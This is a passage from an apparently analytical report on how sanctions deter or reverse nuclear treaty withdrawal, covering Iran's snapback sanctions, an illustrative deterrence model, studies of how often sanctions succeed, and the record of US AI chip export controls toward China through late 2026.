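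### How much the sanctions hurt

The restored UN sanctions probably added little to Iran's economic difficulties. Dolzikova attributed most of the pressure to American sanctions, which had already driven away many foreign companies and banks. She expected Russia and China to ignore the UN measures, and thought this would encourage Iran's other trading partners to do the same.

The UN measures never banned purchases of Iranian oil, and China buys most of it. The EU restored its own oil embargo and froze the assets of Iran's central bank in September 2025, but European companies had little trade left to lose. Annual EU trade in goods with Iran had fallen from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion after the United States left the deal. Trade figures from 2026 are even less useful for measuring the effect of snapback, because war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February.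 The fighting, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and the American naval blockade disrupted Iran's trade far more than another UN sanctions list could have.

Snapback may still have had some effect on countries that take UN obligations more seriously than American ones. In June 2026 the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain joined six Western governments in calling on all states to apply the sanctions, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026). The Emirates' support could matter because traders in Dubai have long handled business for Iran. But by then Iran had attacked both Gulf countries, which gave them other reasons to cut trade.

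### Automatic return and the expiry date

Resolution 2231 removed the veto from the decision to restore sanctions but kept it for later decisions about enforcement. It could have given the restored panel a mandate for as long as the sanctions lasted, and let the Secretary-General appoint its members without the committee's approval. Independent reporting would then have continued. These changes would not have forced Russia to stop selling weapons to Iran, or forced China to search ships, because the Council relies on governments to carry out its sanctions.

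The ten-year limit on snapback probably helped make the clause acceptable to Russia and China. They were giving up the power to protect Iran from the old sanctions, and the limit meant they would get it back in October 2025. But the limit also gave Iran a reason to wait. If Iran could keep the E3 talking until the clause expired, the threat would disappear without Iran making any concessions.

The same date put pressure on the E3. Early in the deal they could threaten snapback and still have it available the following year, but by the summer of 2025 they had to use it or let it expire. Because the process took 30 days, the real deadline was mid-September. Russia was also due to take over the Council's presidency in October, so a late notification could have left a hostile president responsible for putting the draft to a vote. The deadline made the E3's threat more believable, but it left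 Iran only a few weeks to respond while its nuclear sites were in ruins and it was arguing with the IAEA over access.

An extension would have given both sides more time, but Iran would have had to make concessions to keep its relief while staying under the threat of reimposed sanctions for longer. A clause that renewed automatically while a dispute was open might have avoided the need for such a deal, though Russia and China would have been less likely to accept it in 2015.

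Once the E3 had used snapback, they could not threaten it again. They can now offer Iran an end to the restored sanctions, which have no expiry date. Ending them requires an ordinary Security Council resolution, which the United States, Britain and France can each veto. Russia and China deny that the sanctions are in force, so they would have to decide whether to vote for a resolution lifting them.

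## Whether sanctions deter or reverse withdrawal

Snapback did not bring inspectors back to Iran's bombed sites, but the threat of sanctions may still influence other governments that are considering breaking or leaving a treaty. Such a government has to guess how much sanctions would cost it, how soon they would start, and whether other countries would enforce them.

### A model of the threat

Suppose a government compares the benefit of leaving, *B*, with the sanctions it expects afterwards. Let *c* be what sanctions cost it in a given year and *p* the chance that other governments enforce them. The discount factor, *δ*, is the weight the government gives to next year's costs compared with this year's. The threat deters withdrawal when

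*p* × (*c*₀ + *δc*₁ + *δ*²*c*₂ + …) > *B*

where *c*₀ is the cost in the first year after withdrawal, *c*₁ the cost in the second, and so on.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the full cost is 10 a year and the chance of enforcement is 0.6. If sanctions start at full strength and continue indefinitely, the terms in brackets add up to 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100, so the threat is worth 60. If they start at 1 and rise by 1 each year until they reach 10, the terms add up to about 65 and the threat is worth about 39. A government that values leaving at 50 would stay in the treaty under the first threat and leave under the second, although both sets of sanctions eventually reach the same severity.

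Full sanctions also cost the countries imposing them more, and some may refuse to take part. If starting at full strength cuts the chance of enforcement to 35%, the threat is worth only 35, and gradual sanctions are the better threat. With these numbers, the two threats are equal when full sanctions have a 39% chance of enforcement.

| Threat | Chance of enforcement | Expected cost of leaving | Deters a benefit of 50? |
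|---|---|---|---|
| Full sanctions at once | 0.6 | 60 | Yes |
| Rising by 1 a year to 10 | 0.6 | 39 | No |
| Full sanctions at once, with a weaker coalition | 0.35 | 35 | No |
| Full sanctions, starting four years late | 0.6 | 39 | No |

The delay in the last row is close to the time between North Korea's withdrawal and the first UN sanctions on it. Waiting that long weakens the threat of sanctions about as much as raising them gradually over ten years does.

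Gradual sanctions do even worse against a leader who cares mainly about the near future, perhaps because he fears a coup or an invasion. With a discount factor of 0.7, full sanctions have a present value of 20 and gradual ones only 6.5. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure how much a government values a bomb. But the model is useful for finding the questions that the evidence needs to answer: whether more severe sanctions work better, and whether governments believe the threat.

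### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed comes from Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They studied 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000, and divided them into 204 observations because some had several targets or phases. They gave each observation two scores from one to four, one for how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the scores and counted a product of nine or more as a success. By that standard, sanctions succeeded in 70 observations, or 34%.

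Sanctions succeeded in 51% of cases with modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner, and in about 30% of cases that sought major policy changes. They succeeded in 46% of cases against friendly countries but only 19% against hostile ones. Seven of the nine successes against hostile countries also involved military force or the threat of it.

Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments to impose severe sanctions quickly instead of tightening them slowly. Excluding Iraq, whose losses were far larger than any other target's, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its national income, and failed ones 1.6%. Successful episodes lasted an average of 4.4 years, and failed ones 8.4. The difference in duration is weaker evidence for acting quickly than it looks, because episodes with stubborn targets last longer however the sanctions begin. Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge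 that cause and effect run both ways, since a long dispute also gives a rival power time to come to the target's aid. They also recognize that their advice is hard to follow, because severe sanctions over a security issue usually need many countries, and bringing those countries together takes time and often weakens the measures.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition of the study, which covered 115 cases up to 1990. He accepted five. Of the other 35, he thought 18 were decided by military force or the threat of it, eight produced no meaningful concession from the target, six were commercial disputes, and three were unclear. Rhodesia is one of the disputed cases. White rule ended there after 14 years of sanctions, but Pape attributes the result to a guerrilla war.

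Pape rechecked only the claimed successes, so his recount could lower their number but not raise it. Still, his objection matters for nuclear cases, where sanctions and military threats often occur together. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the original researchers, replied to him in the same journal, and he defended his recount in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The dispute is partly about what to measure. Pape wanted to know what sanctions can achieve on their own, while Hufbauer and colleagues also credit sanctions that help other measures succeed.

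The two studies also disagree about severity. Pape found no statistically significant link between a target's economic losses and its willingness to concede. His most striking example was Iraq, which had lost 48% of its national income for over five years without giving in. That example looks weaker now, because Iraq had dismantled its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War. It had done much of what the Security Council most wanted, though nobody outside Iraq could be sure of this at the time.

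A newer dataset includes threats that governments never carried out. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, collected 1,412 cases, of which 567 ended without sanctions. They found 576 successes, including negotiated settlements, and 262 of these came at the threat stage. The success rate was therefore 46% in cases that ended without sanctions and 37% in cases where governments imposed them.

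| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 observations, 1914–2000 | Goal at least partly met, with at least a modest contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| Pape | 115 cases, 1914–1990 | Target conceded a significant part of the demands, and nothing else explains it better | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues | 1,412 cases, 1945–2005 | Target gave in partly or fully | 27% |
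| Morgan and colleagues | The same cases | Target gave in, or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 41% |

None of these figures is the probability that sanctions would stop a state from leaving the NPT. Nearly half of the cases that Morgan and colleagues collected were purely about trade, and a government will give up a tariff more readily than a weapon it thinks it needs to survive. Their finding about coalitions is more useful. Sanctions imposed by several countries succeeded 51% of the time on the strict definition, compared with 31% for those imposed by one. Hufbauer and colleagues found no such difference overall, but when the goal was ambitious, the successful cases involved more international cooperation.

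### The sanctions nobody had to impose

Success rates can also mislead because a threat that works leaves no sanctions to study. Imagine ten governments that want a nuclear weapon. Eight depend on American trade and protection, so they drop the idea when Congress threatens sanctions. The other two have little to lose, so they build the weapon and keep it after the United States imposes sanctions. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions will record two cases and no successes, although the threat stopped the other eight governments. This is a selection effect, because the data include only cases in which the threat failed.

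Including threats solves only part of the problem. Morgan and colleagues count explicit threats against particular countries, but not states that simply comply with a standing law such as the Glenn Amendment. This is reasonable, since counting every law-abiding country as a success would make threats look far too effective. But their data still omit any government that quietly decides against a bomb because of American law.

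Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked for these missing cases by comparing countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. In the late 1970s, Congress made the threat of sanctions much more believable by writing it into law. Miller found that countries that depended on the United States became less likely to start weapons programmes after that, as would be expected if the threat worked. The sanctions the United States imposed mostly failed to stop programmes already under way, because by then only isolated governments were taking the risk. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, its profile of him, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since.

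South Korea and Taiwan are the main examples of a threat stopping a programme that had already begun. In the mid-1970s the United States and Canada pressed South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French plant that could have separated plutonium. Pape counts this among his five successes, though he says the reasons for South Korea's decision are unclear. He counts Taiwan as a failure because it promised in 1976 to stop separating plutonium and then carried on. Taiwan gave up its programme for good only in 1988, after further American pressure. Miller argues in his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), that a threat can work after a programme has begun if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Such a government has a reason to change course once it learns that sanctions are more likely than it thought. A government that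 already expected sanctions has decided that it can bear them.

In the 1970s, exporters also set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, more countries joined the NPT, and the Soviet Union was restraining its own allies. Any of these could explain why fewer programmes began, but they explain less well why the change was concentrated in countries that depended on the United States. That comparison is therefore Miller's stronger evidence. But many of these dependent countries also had American troops or a promise of American protection, and so had less need for a bomb. In *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* (2024), Miller says that Washington restrained its allies through a combination of coercion and reassurance. The threat of sanctions may have worked partly because the United States was also offering protection.

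Other scholars have largely accepted the argument. Bell et al. (2023) list sanctions that deterred new programmes among the successes of American policy, alongside the pressure and persuasion Washington used on West Germany and Sweden. ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, published a roundtable on Miller's later book in which Julia MacDonald called his evidence on sanctions convincing. A contributor to the roundtable also asked whether Congress could maintain its role in nonproliferation now that American politics is so polarised.

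### Who the threat reaches

Miller's research is about starting a weapons programme, which usually comes well before leaving the treaty. A government that gives notice has probably already considered sanctions and decided to go ahead. North Korea had almost no trade with the United States to lose in 2003. So the threat of sanctions probably prevents more withdrawals by discouraging weapons programmes early than by changing a government's mind during the three-month notice period.

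The countries most exposed to American sanctions are also the ones the United States would least like to punish. An American president might decide, for example, that he needed a strong South Korea more than he needed to deter other countries by punishing it. In the model, an ally has a high *c* and a low *p*. Highsmith shows how a president could limit the harm to an ally. Most allies receive no American aid, so cutting it off would do little. The United States could also choose not to demand the return of its nuclear exports, since shipping used fuel and reactor parts back would be very difficult. But ending the ban on arms sales would require a new law, and Congress might refuse, delay or restore only some of the trade. An ally would have to weigh that risk even if it had the president's support.

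Civilian nuclear power can also make a country more vulnerable to sanctions. A Belfer Center policy brief notes that sanctions could cripple the energy programme of a country that relies on nuclear power, and that such countries have not been significantly more likely to seek weapons. It also warns that the decline of the American nuclear industry is weakening this leverage. A country that buys its reactors and fuel from Russia has less reason to worry about an American export ban.

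The threat's effect also depends on what happens to governments that comply. In the model, a state that stayed in the treaty faced no sanctions. If it expects a 0.3 chance of the same sanctions anyway, leaving adds 30 to its expected costs rather than 60. Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (CNAS, 2019) makes this argument without the numbers. Iraq remained under sanctions after it had dismantled its programmes, and the United States then invaded it. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later a NATO air campaign helped to overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Iran lost its sanctions relief in 2018 while it was complying with the nuclear deal. Each case had its own causes, but a government considering a bomb will notice that restraint did not protect any of the three.

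Miller suggests that presidents consult Congress more closely before making such deals, and that the United States be prepared to lift some non-nuclear sanctions as well. These steps would make staying in the treaty more attractive without increasing the penalty for leaving.

### Ostrom's case for starting small

The best argument for mild first penalties comes from research on villages, not states. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom examined communities that managed shared pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without ruining them. She identified eight features of the arrangements that lasted, some of them for centuries. One was graduated sanctions, meaning that people who broke the rules usually received a small penalty at first and a larger one if the offence was serious or repeated. In some Japanese villages, guards who caught a neighbour gathering plants out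 of season could demand a little money or sake. These villages reserved ostracism and banishment for the worst offenders.

Ostrom argued that most people will follow a rule if they believe others are following it too. A small fine reminds the offender that someone is watching and reassures everyone else that cheats get caught. Keeping the fine small also allows for bad luck, since a farmer who takes water out of turn may be trying to save a dying crop, and a ruinous fine could turn him against the system.

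Under nuclear safeguards, some governments file reports late, keep poor records or argue with inspectors over access, and not all of them are hiding a weapons programme. They can correct these faults, and a mild penalty gives them a reason to do so without turning a paperwork dispute into a crisis.

But villagers have advantages that governments lack. They can see who is taking the water, and they usually made the rules themselves. Many NPT members resent the treaty's terms, and the five nuclear powers it recognises can veto any UN penalty. A state can also leave the NPT and keep much of what it learned as a member, whereas a farmer who leaves an irrigation system loses his water.

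A bigger problem is that some breaches are permanent. A farmer who steals water uses it up within days and has to decide again next season whether to cheat, but a state that builds a bomb can keep it for as long as it wants. If the state needs three years after withdrawal to build one, gradual sanctions in the model would cost it about 3 over that time, and full sanctions about 16. Any further cost depends on whether other governments keep punishing a country that now has nuclear weapons. The United States waived its main sanctions on India and Pakistan little more than three years after their tests. If a government expected the same treatment, either threat would be much too weak to outweigh a benefit of 50.

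A trained AI model poses a similar problem because its developer can copy it and training may take only months. Sanctions that increase each year would mostly take effect after the model was finished.

Ostrom's principle allows a severe first penalty when the offence is serious. Governments could respond mildly to a late report and still have severe sanctions ready for a state that expels inspectors or gives notice of withdrawal while holding highly enriched uranium. The hard part would be agreeing on the severe penalties in advance. The Security Council did so for Iran in 2015, through snapback, but it has never adopted a rule that covers every member of the treaty.

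### Harm to civilians

Severe sanctions are a stronger threat partly because they do more damage, and much of that damage falls on people with no say in nuclear policy. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, *The Lancet Global Health*, 2025) covers 152 countries between 1971 and 2022. It estimates that sanctions raised death rates by almost 9% among children under five and by about 2% among people aged 60 to 80. Unilateral sanctions, imposed outside the UN, were associated with about 564,000 deaths a year, with a range of 368,000 to 761,000. The effects were strongest for American and economic sanctions. The study found no statistical evidence of an effect from UN sanctions.

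The main difficulty is estimating how many people would have died without sanctions. Governments often impose them on countries that are already at war, badly run or in economic collapse, where death rates would be higher anyway. Rodríguez and colleagues used several statistical methods to separate the effect of sanctions from the effects of these conditions, but the methods rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. Mark Weisbrot, one of the three researchers, had faced this criticism before. In 2019 he and Jeffrey Sachs blamed American sanctions for tens of thousands of deaths in Venezuela, and the economists Ricardo Hausmann and Frank Muci replied that the country's collapse had begun well before the sanctions. Rodríguez, Weisbrot and their co-author all work for the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank that has long opposed American sanctions. That is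 a reason to examine their methods closely, but not to dismiss their results. In *Beyond national resilience*, a letter to the same journal, Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues (2025) called the evidence compelling and discussed who should be liable for the harm.

Iraq shows the risk of relying on a single figure. For years, opponents of the UN embargo cited a 1999 UNICEF survey as evidence that the embargo had killed about half a million children. In 2017, Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli compared that survey with others carried out after the 2003 invasion, which showed no large rise in child deaths under sanctions, and concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the 1999 data. Iraqis still suffered severe shortages, and the belief that so many children were dying did much to weaken international support for the embargo.

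The UN result in the *Lancet* study does not prove that UN sanctions are harmless. There have been far fewer of them, so an effect would be harder to detect, and since the 1990s the Security Council has tried to design them to limit harm to civilians. The study also combines sanctions imposed for many reasons, so it cannot show how many deaths nuclear sanctions have caused.

Sanctions can hurt a population without putting pressure on its rulers. Pape notes that under sanctions the incomes of black Rhodesians fell while white Rhodesians' standard of living rose, because the government could decide who bore the cost. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded in 47% of cases against democracies and 28% of those against autocracies. The deterrence model depends on the losses of whoever makes the decision, and in a dictatorship those may be only a small part of what the country loses.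 Sanctions on a ruler's own money and suppliers are better targeted but easier to evade, as North Korea's arms dealers did by trading under other names.

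## How chip export controls are tightened and loosened

A ban on AI chips harms ordinary people much less than a trade embargo does, because it blocks only a few specialised products. Chip export controls are the only sanctions on AI compute that any government has used on a large scale. The United States has changed its rules on selling chips to China many times since 2022, but it has rarely tied a change to anything China's government did with AI.

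### Thresholds and licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. It uses a score called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000, which is above the main control threshold of 4,800.

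Chip companies can design products to fall just under a threshold. The first rule, in October 2022, covered only chips that also exchanged data with other chips above a set speed. Nvidia slowed that exchange on its A100 and H100 and sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800. BIS dropped the data-exchange criterion in October 2023, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. Nvidia then offered China the H20, a far slower chip with memory fast enough to run trained models well.

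In January 2026 BIS made more powerful chips eligible for export licences to China. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a chip became eligible if its total processing performance score was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The table compares some chips with those limits, using approximate figures from their makers' specifications.

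| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) | Licence policy for China after January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The AMD chip only just qualifies, which suggests that officials chose the chips first and the numbers afterwards.

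The last column shows the licensing policy, which BIS can also change. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application, and under a presumption of approval, they normally approve it. A licence exception lets an exporter that meets set conditions ship without applying. BIS can move a chip or a country from one policy to another, so it already has most of the steps a graduated sanction would need.

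### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced ones. The United States claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, under which a chip made abroad can need an American licence if American technology, software or equipment helped to produce it. Such a chip remains under American control after a foreign company builds it into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

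BIS has gradually extended this reach. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and claimed authority over more foreign-made goods, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. The next month BIS told chip factories and packaging companies to check their customers more carefully.

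Foreign manufacturers can respond quickly to tighter export controls, as TSMC did to a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Before then, TSMC could check certain Chinese designs itself and make those that fell below the American limits. It must now presume that advanced chips designed by these customers need a licence. TSMC halted affected orders for chips made with processes of 16 nanometres and below, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. Most leading AI chips use processes of 7 nanometres or smaller. Chinese designers can generally still order older 28- and 40-nanometre chips, provided these don't use high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

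South Korea's Samsung also suspended some deliveries while it applied for licences. The suspensions affected smartphone processors as well as AI chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*. An industry insider expected Washington to approve the phone chips but warned of long delays. Even buyers whose chips are likely to be approved may therefore lose months of supply.

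### Few suppliers, several governments

Chip denial can work because a refused buyer has few alternatives. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Officials therefore need to watch only a handful of manufacturers, whereas the UN's cap on North Korean coal depended on hundreds of small importers. Smugglers can still buy chips from resellers, but they cannot easily replace the original source.

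The same concentration gives allied governments a large influence over the controls. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. In 2023, after American pressure, the Dutch and Japanese governments began requiring licences to export some less advanced equipment. If either government loosened its restrictions, Chinese factories could buy better machines and eventually make more of the chips that the United States refuses to sell to China.

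Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warns that overly harsh American controls could lead Japan and the Netherlands to refuse to restrict more equipment, delay their cooperation, or even relax their existing rules. The United States could respond by applying its foreign direct product rule to their equipment, but Carnegie considers broad use of the rule diplomatically risky.

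The Match Act, a bill in Congress, would combine negotiation with that threat. It would give American officials a period to reach agreement with allies, after which the administration would have to impose controls directly on foreign companies' equipment. An earlier version would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. Lawmakers softened it to require American permission instead, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. That change makes the measure more useful as a graduated sanction, since officials could allow or block maintenance as China's conduct changed. But allies would bear much of the cost. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026.

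### A record of reversals

| Date | Change | Effect on supply | Main reason or occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter | China's military use of AI |
| October 2023 | New thresholds, and licences for more countries | Tighter | Chips designed to fit under the old limits |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | Tighter | China's own chip production |
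| January 2025 | Tiers and caps for most of the world | Tighter on paper | Diversion, and keeping the largest data centres in friendly countries |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Tighter | Military use, during a tariff dispute |
| May 2025 | Tiers and caps dropped | Looser | A new administration's objections |
| July 2025 | H20 licences promised | Looser | Trade talks and Nvidia's lobbying |
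| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser | Keeping Chinese buyers on American chips |
| March 2026 | Draft global licensing rule withdrawn | No change | Disagreement in Washington and industry opposition |
| November 2026 | Licences for five more countries, stricter factory checks and limits on rented compute | Tighter | Chinese access to chips through third countries |

The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in its last full week in January 2025, came closest to setting out steps in advance. It divided the world into three groups. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, while countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained shut out. Most other countries fell into a middle group, and each country in it could receive up to 50,000 H100-equivalents between 2025 and 2027. A single developer with all 50,000 could complete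 a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months.

A middle-group country could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States, and data-centre companies could exceed the caps by meeting strict security standards. Buyers could read these conditions and try to satisfy them, but Carnegie found no clear way for a country to join the group of favoured allies. It recommended telling governments that promotion was possible, without listing the exact requirements, so that Washington kept some bargaining power.

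President Trump's administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the tiers, so nobody found out how well they would work. It did not formally repeal them until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*.

### Selling to China again

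In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off billions of dollars in inventory and orders. In July the government said it would grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked the reversal to a trade deal in which China agreed to supply rare earth magnets. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the sales to China.

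The January 2026 rule went further, because the H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. Sellers had to certify that their exports would not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. Total shipments to China could not exceed half the equivalent shipments to users in the United States. The chips also had to pass through an American testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan, which allowed the government to charge a 25% tariff (Tang and Tran, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026).

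Officials can enforce the 50% limit by counting, as with the UN's coal cap. But the UN imposed the coal cap in response to a nuclear test, while the chip cap rises and falls with American demand. China's limit would not rise if it accepted inspections of its AI laboratories, or fall if it trained a dangerous model. Sellers also had to screen their Chinese customers for military links, though Tang and Tran doubt that anyone could reliably check how the chips were used in China.

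Some researchers estimated that China could buy nearly a million H200s under the rule, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were likely to make in 2026. Actual sales were far lower. American officials said in July that H200 exports had been minimal, and Nvidia said in August that it was earning almost nothing from Chinese data centres. By November it had stopped selling licensed H200s. Eastland reports that Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

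These figures overstate how much the loosening mattered. A licence allows a sale, but the buyer's government can still discourage it, as China's did.

### The position in December 2026

For a few days in March 2026, a much wider system seemed possible, because BIS had drafted a rule requiring licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. According to press reports summarised by Fudan University, buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced light checks, and larger projects would have needed prior approval. For more than 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances, and the recipient would have had to make a "matching investment" in American AI.

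The draft became public on 5 March, and the administration withdrew it by 13 March. A White House official said the draft did not reflect Trump's views. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, thought it could help prevent diversion but worried that its global scope was meant to give Washington leverage over allies rather than protect security.

In November BIS took a narrower approach, requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report their shipments every month. The same rule limits the computing power that overseas data centres can rent to Chinese companies. BIS published the rule as Trump travelled to Shenzhen to meet President Xi Jinping, and just after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned following reports linking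 him to a suspected Chinese spy. Huang returned the following week.

Congress may soon make some of the controls harder to reverse. By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the defence act that Congress has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking exported chips, and the Match Act covers equipment. None of the bills had yet become law.

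### Trigger, relief and consistency

A graduated sanction needs a trigger that the target can recognise in advance. The American controls were at first based on a judgment about China's capability. BIS said that its 2022 and 2023 rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips, and to make chips critical for military advantage. China could avoid that trigger only by ceasing to advance. The November 2026 rule responded more directly to conduct, because Chinese companies had been using data centres abroad to get around the earlier controls, but the United States had not announced beforehand that it would respond to this by requiring licences for five more countries.

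The rule's one warning about future conduct is that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or additions to its trade blacklist, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Governments such as Malaysia's therefore know what conduct could bring penalties, although much depends on how American officials interpret "tolerate".

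Those governments also have some idea of how to get better treatment, because BIS will consider how well a country's own export controls work and how closely it cooperates on enforcement. China has no equivalent list of conditions. Trump has talked about selling China Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), and the AI Overwatch Act would set a minimum of 18 months. Both would let China's access improve as newer chips replace the Blackwells at the frontier, whatever China did about AI safety or training limits.

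Consistency is the controls' weakest feature. The government restricted the H20 and then approved it, and left the diffusion rule in place for 18 months without enforcing it. In November the Commerce Department said publicly that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule, which Commerce itself had issued. Trump said one side of his administration wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", and called both views acceptable. To predict the penalty for a future breach, a foreign government would have to guess which side would have more influence at the time.

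The proposed laws would help with consistency but, like the Glenn Amendment, they would make relief harder for a president to offer.

Threatening to cut off China's access to American chips would do little to enforce a future AI agreement, because China already lacks legal access to the best ones and has stopped receiving the second-best. The United States would probably have to grant more access first to have something to take away. It could still tighten controls on equipment, servicing or rented compute, but it has already begun using these measures for other purposes.

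### Chips as a bargaining tool

A permanent ban on chip exports gives the target no reason to change course, though many critics of the reversals think chips should not be part of trade negotiations at all. Carnegie argues that the United States has legitimate interests on many issues and good reasons to use chips to advance them. For example, it suggested that Washington press the Gulf states to stop investing in China's AI and chip industries in return for access to chips.

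The United Arab Emirates is a partial example of chip controls being loosened in return for changed conduct. It accepted American security conditions, removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to two companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The United States could check at least some of the changes the Emirates had made in its technology practices. But the country's size and wealth made it an unusually good customer, so the deal is weak evidence that the same approach would work elsewhere.

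Supporters of sales to China add that a country which depends on American chips has more to lose from a later cutoff. They argue that refusing to sell would push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers and remove that leverage. The argument is reasonable in principle, but Tang and Tran find that the H200 policy did not appear to slow China's efforts to replace American chips. They think the imports were more likely to serve as a stopgap while Chinese production grew, and that strict monitoring conditions on the chips could also encourage China to become independent sooner.

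The main objection to bargaining is that it weakens the link between the penalty and the offence. If Washington restricts chips during a tariff dispute and restores them in return for magnets, China learns that its access depends on trade. One state in the earlier deterrence model expected a 0.3 chance of sanctions even if it complied. If it also thought it had an even chance of getting sanctions lifted in return for minerals or a trade concession, the chance of lasting enforcement after leaving the treaty would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, the same as if it had complied. Leaving would then add nothing to the penalty it expected, apart from the concession itself.

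Such bargains can also give up chips for too little in return. Carnegie gives the example of trading advanced chips for larger foreign purchases of American soybeans, which would please farmers but waste the leverage. It also doubts that the State and Commerce Departments could handle dozens of separate deals. The Biden administration spent months helping to arrange a single agreement between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

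The fees on Chinese sales create a different problem, because the American government now earns money from trade it might need to stop. Suspending a chip licence also does not affect what the buyer has already received, unlike suspending an oil licence. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Center for a New American Security, two American think tanks that Fudan University cites, made similar criticisms of the H200 rule, warning that the sales could add substantially to China's computing power and narrow the American lead.

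These objections apply mostly to trading chips for unrelated concessions. A government could still bargain over inspections, security standards or training limits without weakening the penalty, as long as it kept the same chips out of its tariff talks. The United States has included chips in its tariff talks with China.

### China's countermeasures

China has responded to the chip controls by restricting its own exports. In December 2024, within days of the new American rule on memory and equipment, it stopped exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Manufacturers use these in products from semiconductors to satellites. China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025 and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*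 (2026). It mined only 36% of the world's antimony, so American buyers have a better chance of replacing Chinese antimony.

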